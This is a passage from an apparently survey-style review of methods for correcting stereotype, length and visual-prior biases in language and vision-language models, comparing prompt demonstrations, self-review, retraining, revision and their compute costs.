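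When the reasoning models made mistakes, they often repeated a stereotype as if it were evidence or invented details to support it. Luo and colleagues described these two errors to the models and asked them to review their reasoning. This raised accuracy on ambiguous items from 84.3% to 91.0% in a 7-billion-weight model and from 78.9% to 87.0% in an 8-billion-weight model. Accuracy on clear items fell by less than two points in each, a much smaller loss than with Self-Debiasing. Like Self-Debiasing, the method didn't use demonstrations.

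Reasoning can greatly increase the effect of demonstrations. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, on BBQ questions about age and social class. They removed the "unknown" option and added cues to the prompt, such as three examples that all favoured the same group. Turning on reasoning increased the effect of these examples, measured in log odds, by an average of 251%. With an increase of that size, examples that raised the probability of a choice from 50% to 62% without reasoning would raise it to about 85% with reasoning. Appeals to emotion and statements of the user's preference didn't strengthen in this way.

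The models' written reasoning in a related task, about which group of people to save, suggests a cause. They often looked for a hidden rule that would explain the examples. This is useful if the examples are balanced but risky if they aren't. Blandfort and colleagues tested only one-sided sets of examples, so it is still unknown how much balanced ones would correct these models.

Without any cue, the models linked bad traits to the poorer person 68% of the time. Averaged over the different cues, it was easier to push them away from this stereotype than further towards it, which is promising for correction in general. But in about a tenth of the cases where cues had a significant effect on BBQ, they moved the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. Examples were among the cues least likely to backfire.

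### Other groups and other formats

A prompt can't include examples for every group and every stereotype, so a practical correction has to carry over to cases the prompt doesn't show. The WinoBias results suggest this may be difficult even within one stereotype. When all sixteen examples were easy sentences whose answers went against the gender stereotype, Si and colleagues still measured a gap of 17.3 points on the hard sentences, compared with 8.1 when the examples included both easy and hard sentences.

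There is weak evidence that examples about one group can help with another. *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model criticises its first answer and then revises it. The prompt for the criticism includes both ambiguous and clear BBQ examples, all from categories other than the one being tested. When Luo and colleagues ran the method on their two smaller reasoning models, accuracy rose by 2.5 and 3.7 points on ambiguous items and by 0.5 and 1.1 points on clear ones. But the criticism and revision may account for all of the improvement, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the examples.

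Small changes in prompt format also affect measured bias. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, asked twelve older open models BBQ's gender questions in nine formats, which differed only in the instruction and the capitalization of the option letters. Without examples, measured bias on clear items varied between formats by 12.7 to 34.1 points, depending on the model. Four examples from another category, with the stereotyped groups replaced by neutral letters, reduced this variation in ten of the twelve models. In Llama 2 13B it fell from 34.1 points to 7.5, but in the 7B version it rose from 12.7 to 16.7. A correction tested in only one format may therefore look stronger or weaker than it is.

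Parrish and colleagues found that two of the larger models they tested relied on gender stereotypes more when the text used names such as "Robert" than when it used words such as "man". Demonstrations that refer to people in only one of these ways may not correct answers to questions that use the other.

Free text is a harder test because the model has no list of answers to choose from. The review prompt used by Luo and colleagues also worked there, raising the share of completions without stereotypes, as judged by GPT-4o, from 79.0% to 83.5% in one model and from 75.5% to 80.8% in the other. BBQ-style demonstrations might transfer less well, because much of what they teach is when to choose "unknown", which isn't an option for a model writing a biography or a story.

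## Image models that answer from expectation instead of from the picture

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, studied a bias that comes from models' general training rather than from fine-tuning. They tested vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. When such a model is shown a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs the bird has, it often answers "2", apparently because it recognises the bird and gives the usual number instead of counting.

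Recent models still answer from expectation. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to count parts of familiar things in 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had an ordinary picture and one in which the number of parts was altered, such as a car with six wheels. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number, so most of these errors weren't random miscounts.

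### Separating the bias from the answer format

Examples can raise accuracy just by showing a model what kind of answer to give. That should help about equally on ordinary and altered pictures, whereas correcting the bias should help mainly on altered ones. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of picture across five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and locating one object relative to another.

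The researchers used 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. They generated both kinds with Google's Gemini so that traces of image generation wouldn't distinguish the altered ones. Two of the researchers labelled every picture without knowing the intended answer, and the team kept a picture only if both chose that answer. They rejected 426 of the 936 altered pictures, some for poor quality.

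Wang and colleagues balanced the labels in their examples. This matters because *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work* (2024) had found that models given similar pictures as examples did no better than a majority vote over the examples' labels. They also used equal numbers of ordinary and altered pictures where they could, so about half the examples in such a set contradict the model's expectation, as in a feature-balanced set for length. They averaged the results over ten sets of examples.

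### Gains on altered pictures

With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The version with 32 billion weights gained 15.1 points on altered pictures, from about 61% to 76%, and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Gemma 4 31B, from a different family, gained about 19 points on altered pictures and lost about 1 on ordinary ones. The next table shows the change in points for three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

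| Task | 8B, altered | 8B, ordinary | 32B, altered | 32B, ordinary | 235B, altered | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg counting | +8.6 | 0 | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +6.7 | +3.3 | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +4.8 | +7.5 | +12.3 | 0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Object direction | −11.5 | +0.5 | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | −3.4 | +7.8 | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

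The gains at 4 and 8 billion weights were smaller and less concentrated on altered pictures. At 8 billion, three of the five tasks improved more on ordinary pictures than on altered ones, and results on object direction got worse overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models use the examples mostly to learn the format.

The object direction results are weaker evidence than the table suggests. All of the altered pictures in that task show things facing up or down, and none of the ordinary ones do, so the examples may have helped by showing that "up" and "down" are possible answers. (The picture counts imply a similar split for spatial relation, between top or bottom and the other four answers.) Wang and colleagues reply that this should have helped models of every size, whereas the 8B model got worse. But a small model might make poorer use of the hint. Results on altered pictures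 also improved at both larger model sizes for counting, colour and shape, which don't have this problem.

Wang and colleagues also report overall gains of 9.7 to 30.3 points for five model families, but for three of them the averages don't match the paper's task-by-task scores. The last column below shows the gain recalculated from those scores, with each task weighted by its number of pictures.

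| Model | No examples | Sixteen examples | Reported gain | Gain from task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% | 9.7 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% | 11.5 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% | 15.5 | 2 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% | 18.3 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% | 30.3 | 20 |

By the recalculated figures every family still improves, but two of them hardly do.

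### When counting replaces recall

With examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs in altered pictures rose from 4.2% to only 35.8%, while Gemma 4 31B's rose from 21.3% to 70.1%. Both large Qwen3-VL models also lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary animals. A model that recalls the usual number of legs is right about every ordinary animal, however badly it counts. Once examples lead it to count instead, its counting errors affect ordinary pictures too.

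The size of that loss is uncertain, and it may have been a gain. The paper lists 90 of the 200 counting pictures as ordinary. If that is right, the 32B model's other scores imply a rise of about 7 points. They imply a fall only if about 60 were ordinary. Sixty seems more likely, because seven of the ten models in the comparison scored exactly 30.0% without examples, which is what a model would score by always giving the usual number if 60 of the 200 pictures were ordinary.

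### What the examples have to show

Wang and colleagues varied the content of the 16 examples to see which part mattered. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 32B on leg counting, with ordinary and altered pictures combined.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals, with leg counts | 54.4% |
| Animals, with leg counts, but every picture blank | 28.4% |
| Circles, with the number of circles | 43.5% |
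| Animals, with their colours | 34.6% |
| Traffic signs, with their shapes | 25.2% |

Examples with blank pictures made the model slightly worse, so a longer prompt or a familiar format can't account for the improvement. But examples of counting circles gave about half of the full gain, even though they can't contradict anything the model expects of a peacock. Similarly, clean demonstrations weakened backdoors without containing the trigger. The circle examples may help by making it clear that the task is to count.

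Examples still improved accuracy when the question stated the expectation in words. Starting the question with a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" lowered accuracy without examples from 33.0% to 28.9%, but 16 examples raised it to 51.0%. In *CounterCount*, a warning that some pictures were altered raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only 4.3 points.

Examples helped less in an earlier study, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the leg-counting task. It tried two examples, one animal with four legs and one with five. GPT-4.1 improved from 9.5% to 25.3%, but o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, improved only from 0.2% to 1.8%. o4-mini's reasoning sometimes rejected the labels in the prompt as mistaken. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small number of examples and the narrow range of labels. Those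 may have contributed, but GPT-4.1 improved with the same kind of examples, so the model matters too. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, reasoning before answering brought no consistent benefit, although they limited the output to 1,024 tokens.

### Where the model looks

To find out how the examples work, Wang and colleagues measured the model's attention to different parts of the picture. Qwen3-VL turns each picture into 256 tokens, and the researchers looked up the words closest to each token's internal representation. In the peacock picture, tokens close to "peacock" suggest the expected answer, and those close to "leg" show the true one.

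With 16 examples in the prompt, attention moved from "peacock"-type tokens to "leg"-type tokens in all four models measured. In Qwen3-VL 32B, the average "peacock"-type token lost 0.0029 of the model's attention to the picture, and the average "leg"-type token gained 0.0012. These shifts are sizeable, since each token would get 0.0039 if the model spread its attention evenly.

Attention measurements show where a model could be getting information, but not whether that information determined its answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention patterns can produce the same prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes later experiments in which removing heavily attended words often changed little, while removing others sometimes ruined the result. The same problem arises with pictures. Liu,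 Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Seeing but Not Believing* that the deeper layers of several models focused on the right part of the picture even when the models answered wrongly.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL 8B's attention to the relevant parts of the picture was 35.2% higher when it counted correctly. As a better test of whether attention matters, they directly increased attention to those parts in 14 models. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. Misdirected attention seems to be a fairly small part of the problem, at least with this method of redirecting it.

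### Masking parts of the picture

Wang and colleagues also masked the tokens that suggest the expected answer, so that the model could not draw on them when answering, and compared this with masking an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows Qwen3-VL 32B's combined accuracy on ordinary and altered pictures.

| Task | No mask | Random tokens masked | Expected-answer tokens masked | Sixteen examples, no mask |
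|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg counting | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Shape | 86.4% | 79.2% | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| Object direction | 73.2% | 70.0% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Spatial relation | 64.8% | 65.3% | 68.2% | 71.0% |

Masking the tokens that suggest the expected answer beat random masking on every task, also in Gemma 4 31B. This is good evidence that those parts of the picture cause some of the errors. The evidence is less direct for the direction and spatial relation tasks. These have no single expected answer, so the researchers masked tokens that named the object instead.

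Masking the tokens that show the true answer, while leaving the 16 examples in the prompt, lowered accuracy on leg counting from 54.4% to 24.3%, below the score without examples. Even with the examples, the model evidently still relies on seeing the legs.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) points out that masking one direct connection leaves indirect ones open, because other tokens may already have copied the information. The masks here applied only while the model generated its answer, so some information about the peacock could still get through. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that cutting a path shows what happens without it, but not whether the model normally relies on it.

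The experiments also don't show that examples work in the same way as the mask, since two different treatments can fix the same error. One could test this by masking the expected-answer tokens with the examples in place. If the examples had already stopped the model from relying on those tokens, the mask should have little further effect. Another test would copy activations from a run with examples into a run without them and check whether this also corrects the answer.

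Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used this kind of copying to study pictures such as a blue banana, but with no demonstrations in the prompt. They replaced a model's activations for the altered picture with those for an ordinary one, at a layer where the two answers were competing. This switched 60 to 84% of answers from the colour in the picture to the expected colour. Nearly all the effect came from replacing activations at the picture's tokens, and replacing them at the last token alone did almost nothing.

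### Selecting an ability

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples select an ability the model already has rather than supply a missing one. In their account, the model can answer from expectation or from the picture, and the examples make it more likely to use the picture, much as evidence outweighs a prior in the formula discussed earlier.

Independent evidence suggests that models often encode visual details that they don't report. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that most of their ten models encoded the altered colour about equally strongly whether they answered correctly or not. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of one model's vision component. The classifier distinguished four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95% of the time, but the full model answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

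The main evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, that examples can't supply a missing ability, is a test with 450 pictures of plain shapes. Each picture had between 8 and 16 shapes, which models count poorly even though nothing in the picture suggests a usual number. If examples taught counting, accuracy should have risen for every number of shapes, but the results were uneven, and examples lowered accuracy for 10 and 15 shapes. Examples also helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer.

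A result from Vo and colleagues also supports this. When they added a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13.0% of the time, down from 97.3%. Its accuracy still reached only 8.3%, because it mostly replaced the usual number with other wrong numbers.

Sixteen examples spread over nine possible counts show most counts only once or twice, though. That is weak teaching, and several hundred examples might do better. The reasoning could also be circular, because if success proves that the model had the ability and failure proves that it didn't, no result could count against the hypothesis. Testing it requires a separate measure of the ability, which the pictures of plain shapes can provide.

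With 16 examples, InternVL3.5 38B's accuracy at counting up to eight circles rose from 63.8% to 89.1%, but its accuracy at counting animal legs rose only from 30.0% to 30.6%. The model could count small numbers and the examples helped it do so, but they hardly weakened its expectations about animals. The ability to count may be necessary for the correction, but it isn't sufficient.

The hypothesis is also too strong as a general claim about in-context learning. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues for something close to it, that prompts steer a model by extrapolating from what it learned in training. But *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work that separates recognising a familiar task from learning links between inputs and labels that pretraining didn't provide. Models that learn arbitrary or flipped labels from a prompt are learning at least some such links. The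 evidence better fits a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which a few examples can easily change which skill a model applies, or what it calls the answer, but seldom improve a difficult skill such as counting.

### Whether this applies to fine-tuned biases

The occupation scores from Matton and colleagues suggested that a model's ability to do a task can remain after biased fine-tuning. If so, a model with a planted length bias resembles an image model shown a picture of a three-legged peacock.

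Fine-tuning can also damage the ability itself or the model's capacity to learn from examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which further training on a new language almost eliminated in-context learning within 2,000 steps. A failed correction therefore has more possible causes in a fine-tuned model than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which left the models unchanged.

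On the other hand, a deliberately introduced bias may be easier to correct. Two-legged birds appear throughout a model's training data, and expecting a bird to have two legs is nearly always right, whereas Schoch and Ji's length rule came from 200 examples. This might explain why demonstrations offset the length bias in Llama 3 8B while Qwen3-VL 8B improved so little on altered pictures, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

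The hypothesis could be tested on a length bias by also measuring accuracy on medium-length inputs. These would serve the same purpose as the plain shapes, since the rule "long means False" gives little guidance on them. If a fine-tuned model classifies them well but fails on long True inputs, balanced demonstrations should help. If it does badly on both, and the original model did well, fine-tuning has probably damaged the skill, and the hypothesis predicts that a few examples won't restore it.

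## Putting the correction in the prompt or in the weights

If fine-tuning has damaged the skill itself, demonstrations can restore little of it, and the model needs retraining. Retraining may be the better choice even where demonstrations work, because the correction then doesn't depend on the prompt. Schoch and Ji call such updates "costly" but don't calculate the cost.

### Three ways to retrain

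The simplest form of parameter-level debiasing is to fine-tune the model again on feature-balanced data, but finding enough examples is hard. The invented biased dataset described earlier has only ten long pairs labelled True and ten short pairs labelled False, so its largest feature-balanced subset contains 40 of the 200 pairs. A developer who wants a larger balanced set has to find more pairs of these two rare kinds.

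If the shortcut is a word, a program can write the missing examples. Counterfactual data augmentation copies each training sentence and changes only the word that indicates the group, so "The nurse said she was tired" also appears with "he". With both versions in the data, that word no longer predicts the rest of the sentence.

Such copies can read unnaturally, and training on them can make a model worse at language in general. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with a method they call Context-CDA. They swap the gender words in a collection of news commentary and have Llama 3 8B rewrite each altered sentence with more context. They then discard the 30% of rewrites that the model they want to correct is most uncertain about, and fine-tune the model on the rest.

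To measure uncertainty, they sample several versions of a sentence, group the versions that mean the same thing, and average −log p over the groups, where p is the total probability of a group. The result is 0.69 if the probability is spread evenly over two meanings, and 2.3 if it is spread evenly over ten.

The table shows their results for two small, early models. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which a model ranks a stereotyped association above its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage of items on which it ranks a meaningful association above a meaningless one.

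| Training | BERT, stereotype | BERT, language | GPT-2, stereotype | GPT-2, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Plain copies | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Plain copies lowered BERT's language ability by more than 11 points, and the rewriting avoided most of that loss. But much of the bias remained. Context-CDA moved GPT-2's bias score about half of the way to 50, and BERT's less than a quarter of the way.

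Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, train directly for equal treatment. Their method first gives the model neutral descriptions of a person and collects the words it considers most likely for that person's gender or race. Further prompts expand these words into lists, and the researchers use the lists to build sets of sentences that differ only in the group word. Fine-tuning then reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for the n sentences in a set:

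L = (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ m), where m = (1/n) Σ pⱼ.

Here pᵢ gives the model's probabilities for the next word after sentence i, and m is the average of the pᵢ over the set. KL(p ‖ m), the sum of p(w) log[p(w)/m(w)] over all words w, measures how far p is from m.

Suppose a model predicts "nurse" 80% of the time and "doctor" 20% for a sentence about a woman who works in a hospital, and does the reverse for a man. The average is 50% for each word, and both KL terms are 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.19, so L is 0.19. If the split narrows to 60% and 40%, L falls to 0.02, and it reaches zero when the predictions are the same. This training needs no labels. But L is also zero for a model that answers "nurse" for everyone or ignores the sentence, so someone has to check separately that the model can still do its task.

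On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, BERT's score for gender fell from 58.0% to the ideal of 50.0%, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 60.3% to 54.1%. BERT's average on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, hardly changed, from 79.2 to 79.1.

The training covered only gender and race. BERT moved closer to 50% in five of the seven other categories and further away in two, including age, which rose from 55.2% to 63.2%. Retraining against one bias can evidently make another worse. The formula also penalises some associations that, as Lan and colleagues point out, are harmless common knowledge, such as that Christians are more likely than other people to be in a church.

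### The same correction by three routes

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri et al., 2026) delivers the same corrections through the prompt, training and revision. It adapts five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who defies the stereotype. Each becomes a three-step procedure. For the statement "Women are too emotional to be good leaders", one procedure is to identify the stereotype, explain why it may be wrong, and replace it with a judgement based on skills and experience.

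The prompt version puts a procedure before the question, either alone or with a worked example based on that statement. The example is a looser demonstration than most discussed so far, because it shows a corrected statement instead of a question with its label. The training version uses LoRA to fine-tune each model for three passes over 480 examples, mostly corrections. In the revision version, the model answers the question, then receives its answer with the procedure and a request to remove any bias.

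They tested three models on CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet (the source of the stereotype scores above), BBQ, WinoBias and WinoGender. WinoGender measures how often an answer changes when only the gender in a sentence is changed. The biases came from the models' general training and had not been planted. The table gives the average distance from an unbiased score, in points, calculated from the paper's results with the five benchmarks weighted equally.

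| Correction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 9.8 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Procedure and one example in the prompt | 19.0 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Training | 14.5 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| Training, plus procedure in the prompt | 15.0 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| Training, plus procedure and one example | 13.0 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Revision | 7.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
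| Training and revision | 6.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

Revision worked best by a wide margin, and training alone did very little. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for each model on each benchmark, counting BBQ's ambiguous and unambiguous questions separately, for 18 comparisons in all. Revision produced a clear improvement in 13 of them and training alone in two. Adding training to revision helped the smallest model but made the other two slightly worse.

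The results for the procedure alone are uncertain because two of the paper's tables disagree about CrowS-Pairs. The bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 14.9 points in one table and rose by 2.3 in the other. With the less favourable figures, the averages for the two Llama models would be 13.2 and 10.3, so the procedure would have helped the smaller model a little and the larger one not at all.

The worked example overcorrected. On CrowS-Pairs, it reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B preferred the stereotyped sentence from 65% to 21%, much as opposite demonstrations reversed the length bias. On BBQ, all three models scored zero for bias on both kinds of question. They may have answered "unknown" every time, and the paper gives no BBQ accuracies that could rule this out.

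A small test on free text adds to the suspicion. GPT-5.5 graded 50 continuations by Llama 3.1 8B from 0 to 2 for refusing or deflecting. The average was 0.10 without correction, 1.94 with the worked example, 0.34 with revision and 0.10 with training. Revision and training both lowered a six-point harm score modestly, from 0.96 to 0.76, so revision's large advantage on the benchmarks didn't appear in this test.

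Whether one example helps after training depends on the model. Compared with training alone, adding an example reduced the average distance by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.4 for Llama 3.3 70B, but increased it by 1.5 for Qwen3.5. The 70B model's entire improvement came from the doubtful zero on BBQ.

Training also reduced the effect of the procedure and example. Before training, the two together lowered each model's CrowS-Pairs score by 41 to 44 points. Afterwards they lowered it by 33 points in Qwen3.5 and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, and barely changed it in Llama 3.3 70B. This could be another case of fine-tuning weakening a model's response to its prompt, though here the training and the prompt were meant to produce the same behavior. Raj and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

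This study doesn't rule out correcting bias by changing the weights. There were few training examples, and they were statements with corrections, quite unlike the multiple-choice questions and sentence pairs in the tests. Another method in the same comparison, a form of fine-tuning designed to reduce bias, lowered the averages to 12.0, 2.7 and 7.7, in the order of the table. Someone correcting a length bias could also train on the task the model gets wrong, which should be easier than teaching it a general procedure for rejecting stereotypes.

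### What an update costs

Figures from the length-bias study allow a rough comparison of the computation needed for prompting and fine-tuning. Inputs in PAWS-X, one of its datasets, average about 58 words, so sixteen demonstrations add about 930 words to every query. One training pass over 200 such examples covers about 11,600 words, as much text as the demonstrations add to 12 or 13 queries.

Training costs more per word than reading, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. If it costs three times as much, one pass costs the same as the demonstrations in 37 or 38 queries. The length of the examples cancels out, so the number of queries at which the two routes cost the same is

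3 × passes × training examples / demonstrations.

By this measure, the update takes little compute. A model that classifies a few hundred texts a day would, within hours, save as much compute as one pass uses. But one pass may not be enough. Raj and colleagues made three, and Parihar and colleagues found that their bias scores settled only after 75 to 85 passes.

Prompt caching, by contrast, favors putting the correction in the prompt. If every prompt opens with the same text, a provider can store the model's intermediate results for that text and reuse them at a lower price. The table shows how these factors change the answer, using 200 training examples throughout and assuming that cached text costs one tenth of the usual price.

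| Demonstrations per query | Training passes | Cached | Queries at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | No | 38 |
| 16 | 3 | No | 113 |
| 16 | 80 | No | 3,000 |
| 16 | 1 | Yes | 375 |
| 160 | 1 | No | 4 |

The last row matters for a strong bias, since the prior that was hardest to correct in the earlier worked example needed 160 feature-balanced demonstrations. Caching also conflicts with the advice to reshuffle the examples for each question, because the model has to process them again whenever the order changes. A compromise is to prepare a few fixed orders and rotate through them.

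Revision adds only a short procedure to the prompt, but it runs the model twice. Raj and colleagues measured an increase from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike the computation for a weight update, this extra time keeps adding up as the model processes more inputs.

This sum leaves out much of what retraining requires. Someone needs access to the weights, or a provider that offers fine-tuning, and enough memory to train the model. They also need 200 correctly labelled examples instead of sixteen. At a minute each, labelling takes more than three hours instead of about a quarter of an hour, and long True and short False examples may take longer to find than to label. Then they have to test whether the new model has become worse at other things, as BERT did on age. The methods also differ widely in computing time. Lan and colleagues needed half an hour for their correction,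 and list 20 and 41 hours for two earlier methods.

Schoch and Ji call an update costly. For a small correction like this one, that is true only if the cost includes people's time and access to the model, because the computing costs little. But 200 balanced examples may not be enough to undo the effect of 200 biased ones, so the cost could be higher.

### What the prompt leaves in place

The length bias returns in full if a colleague calls the model from another program without the demonstrations, or if a software update drops them from the prompt. Users can't tell this from the output, because a biased "False" looks the same as a justified one. Anyone who downloads the model gets the biased version, whatever its developer puts in their own prompts.

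Research on unlearning shows how different correcting a model's outputs can be from correcting its weights. Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data, for instance because a person has used their legal right to have their data deleted. The sure way is to retrain without those examples, which is very expensive for a large model.

Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (*In-Context Unlearning*, 2024) tried to get the same behaviour from a prompt. They put the examples to be forgotten at the start of the prompt with randomly changed labels, which makes the model less confident about them. They then added other examples with correct labels to keep the change from affecting the rest of the task, and put the question last.

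To judge the unlearning, the researchers compared the model's errors on the forgotten examples with those of models that had never trained on them. The unlearning counts as successful if a statistical test can't distinguish the two. The prompts did about as well as methods that change the weights, and sometimes better. With prompts, Llama 2 7B ran on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, while a standard method that changes the weights needed one with 80.

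Yet the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so without it the model still shows the influence of the examples. The method also requires the operator to keep the data. In the paper's illustration, Alice asks a company to delete her record, but her name, net worth and postcode appear in the prompt that makes the model "forget" it. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe their method as a way to patch a model until its owner can update or retrain it, and it is sensible to think of demonstrations that offset a bias in the same way.

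### Asking the original model

A developer who still has the model from before fine-tuning can also have that original model give the final answer. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) first put a question to the fine-tuned model, then give the original model both the question and the fine-tuned model's answer, and use its response. The method needs no training, only text access to both models.

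The method was designed for a different kind of damage, the loss of general abilities. For example, models fine-tuned to estimate the nutrients in a meal often gave estimates for messages unrelated to food. The parent models recognised such messages 98.8% of the time, the fine-tuned models 22.6%, and the combination 98.0%. Over 19 pairs of models, the method kept 92.0% of what fine-tuning had gained and recovered 94.2% of what it had lost.

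The parent of a model with a planted length bias never learned the length rule, so it might be able to correct the biased model's answers. But Tang and colleagues tell the parent to treat the fine-tuned model's answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and a bare "False" gives the parent nothing to check. They didn't test biased models. The method would probably work better if the fine-tuned model also had to explain its label, since the parent could then detect an explanation that doesn't fit the text.

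### Choosing a route

Many people can correct a model only through its prompt. For them, a feature-balanced set of demonstrations is worth trying if they can measure the result on prior-conflicting examples. The prompt is also the better place for a correction that someone needs today or isn't yet sure about, since it's as easy to remove as to add. It is also better when the model handles only a few dozen queries of the affected kind.

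Retraining is better for a model that other people will run, because the developer can't control their prompts. It is also better when the model gets heavy traffic, or when the bias is so strong that offsetting it takes a hundred or more demonstrations. For a hidden trigger, changing the weights or replacing the model is clearly better, since clean demonstrations often weakened the trigger without removing it. If the model does badly even on inputs where the shortcut doesn't favor any answer, it probably needs to learn the task again.

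The evidence doesn't show whether prompting or training corrects a planted bias more. Nobody seems to have given the same balanced examples to the same biased model, once as demonstrations and once as training data. In the nearest comparison, Matton and colleagues tested balanced training against averaging over edited copies, not against demonstrations.

A developer with access to the weights can correct the bias in the prompt first and retrain later. If sixteen balanced demonstrations restore accuracy on long True inputs, the model still has the skill, and retraining on balanced data has a good chance of working. If they don't, a larger set can help show whether the bias is just strong or the model has lost the skill. Feature-balanced demonstrations can stay in the prompt after retraining if they still improve accuracy. The developer has to remove opposite demonstrations, because they would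 push the corrected model into the reverse bias.
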